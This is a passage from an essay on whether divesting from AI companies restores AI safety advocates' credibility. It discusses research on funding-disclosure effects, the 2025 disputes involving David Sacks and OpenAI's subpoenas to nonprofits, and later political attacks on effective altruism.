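NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) took the doctors' side. The Incidental Economist also thought the discount could be rational, because a reader cannot see whether a company has withheld data or failed to publish unfavourable trials. But it added that examples of bad behaviour by drug companies don't show how large the discount should be.

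The participants in Kesselheim's study knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were interested in funding disclosure, which may have made them look for it. Other studies have found less effect. The 2014 study of general practitioners found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts had a large effect on their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a later trial with Dutch psychiatrists, found no link between disclosing industry funding and how reliable they thought a study was.

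The doctors in Kesselheim's study could read about how each trial worked. Readers of a prediction about AI systems that don't exist yet have much less to check, so they may reasonably give more weight to who funded it. Funding should matter less for technical AI safety research that others can replicate.

None of these experiments involved AI experts, and none tested what happens when someone divests after an accusation. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people the same warning about AI from an expert who never owned shares in an AI company, one who owns shares and discloses them, and one who gave up shares after criticism. If people placed more trust in the expert who divested than in the one who kept the shares, divestment would have restored some credibility. If they placed less, the argument that divesting concedes the critics' point would look much stronger.

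### The accusations and subpoenas of October 2025

In October 2025 a White House official and an OpenAI executive questioned the motives of AI safety advocates within the same week. On 14 October David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to write rules that help it against competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

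Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears about AI. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to have endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report on safety. Sacks's charge resembled Politico's licensing argument from 2023, but he aimed it at the company instead of its shareholders' charity. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, replied that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government.

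That week Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's subpoenas (legal orders for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit mission, and Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, had filed a legal brief supporting him. Other nonprofits had publicly objected to OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon said this "raised transparency questions about who was funding them" and whether they were coordinating.

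OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among them. OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and also asked Encode about its work on SB 53.

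The Decoder reports that OpenAI also used the subpoena to ask who financed Encode. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 before joining Encode, said of Musk: "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." Calvin called the subpoena intimidation. Kwon denied this and said OpenAI was preserving evidence for the lawsuit.

Recipients and legal experts told The Verge that the subpoenas looked like a campaign of intimidation with real consequences. Many nonprofit leaders feared retaliation and would speak to Zeff only anonymously. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

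OpenAI's question about funding was legitimate, since a nonprofit that takes part in a public dispute should be willing to name its funders. But a subpoena gives the answer to an opponent in a lawsuit, and the public may never see it. A subpoena can also frighten donors and use up a small group's money. Voluntary disclosure would have informed more people and done less harm.

The subpoenas are some evidence against the view that concessions cause further demands. Encode and the other three recipients mentioned above are not known to have taken any of the steps in the table. OpenAI asked about their money because they had opposed its plans. Anthropic had also conceded nothing before Sacks attacked it. Later attacks on people who did make concessions may therefore have had little to do with those concessions.

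By November the argument was again about Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025), reporting on Sacks's complaint about a "doomer industrial complex", cited a description of Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. A spokesperson replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and wanted people to enjoy its benefits. This reasonably defended the organisation's views, but Sacks was also complaining about the amount of money behind them.

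### Committed opponents

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a useful test of whether giving up money satisfies critics. Press accounts said he left two months before his shares would have vested. If money were the main objection, giving up a large sum before anyone asked should have helped him.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was not satisfied. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt". But he described the resignation as part of a media strategy by effective altruists, and Coxon as a believer who had made up his mind before joining the AI companies. Coxon could not have answered that criticism by giving up more money.

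*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. It sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports. Johnston argues that the accusers therefore have conflicts of interest too. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to be neutral, but it doesn't remove anyone's conflict of interest. Some critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left.

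Johnston sympathises with the safety groups and searched for accounts that were already promoting these attacks, so his collection can't show how common such views are. He thinks the sudden interest in METR probably came from an essay Dario Amodei had just published about slowing AI development, which is a simpler explanation than METR's rule on donations.

Senior officials also criticised effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". A 2024 survey found that 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, which gives a Republican administration a reason to dislike them regardless of what shares their donors own.

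Divestment therefore seems unlikely to change committed opponents' minds. It still has some value because it deprives them of a good argument, even if they find another. They might have made more use of the conflict-of-interest charge if Hendrycks had kept his shares or Moskovitz had personally made billions from Anthropic's listing.

### Legislators and the public

Undecided legislators are a more important audience, but the evidence about them is thin. On 16 September 2026, during the attacks on effective altruism, a bipartisan group of House members sent their leaders a letter asking them to advance AI safeguards. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), they wanted Congress to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The attacks had not stopped members of both parties from publicly supporting safeguards, but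 there is no sign that the signers knew or cared who had given up shares.

Some officials have changed their minds for other reasons. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later reported that a new frontier model had led members of the administration to reconsider the risks. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Still, a powerful new model is a more likely reason for officials to change their minds than a change in Open Philanthropy's donors.

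California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, after Hendrycks had divested, and signed SB 53 a year later. Encode had helped draft SB 53 too, so a bill could still become law with support from the same kind of advocates. The contents of the two bills probably mattered more, because Newsom had objected to what SB 1047 covered.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027 and may ask different questions about money. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised. Its categories include AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, but none is specifically for AI safety donors. Bass's proposed investigation of METR may therefore get less support than it would have under Republicans, even if METR changes nothing.

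Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Zeff cites a Pew study in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and another study in which voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe.

These polls measure worry about AI, not trust in the experts who warn about it. Someone could fear AI and still think the Center for AI Safety is a front for its donors, or trust Hendrycks completely and think he is wrong. To learn whether the steps helped, a pollster would have to ask about trust in particular experts before and after people heard about those experts' finances. Most people have probably never heard of Good Ventures, so even a large change in its finances might not affect their answers.

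### The objection to concentrated influence

Some critics would object even if no AI safety donor had ever owned shares in an AI company. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) makes the case through satire, imagining a country that ignores experienced aviation engineers and spends almost all its drone safety money on recent graduates and bloggers, who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out humanity.

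The joke is about who gets paid to define the danger. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian made a related complaint in 2023, that the focus on extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI already causes. If Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit sold its Anthropic shares and bought government bonds, the same grantmakers could still fund the same experts, so Greenwood would have no reason to withdraw the objection.

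The comparison with drones has weaknesses. Aviation engineers had decades of crashes to learn from, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people. Greenwood's story also depends on the danger being absurd, which is the point in dispute. Philanthropists began paying for this work partly because governments and companies were doing little of it, so without philanthropic money there might have been less research rather than more varied research.

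But these replies don't answer the complaint that funding is concentrated among a few grantmakers. Even if the danger is real, those grantmakers can be wrong about which parts of it matter or which policies would help, and researchers who disagree with them have fewer places to seek funding. A large funder could respond by setting aside part of its budget for work on AI's harms that its own staff would not have chosen, and letting outside reviewers with different views decide who gets the money.
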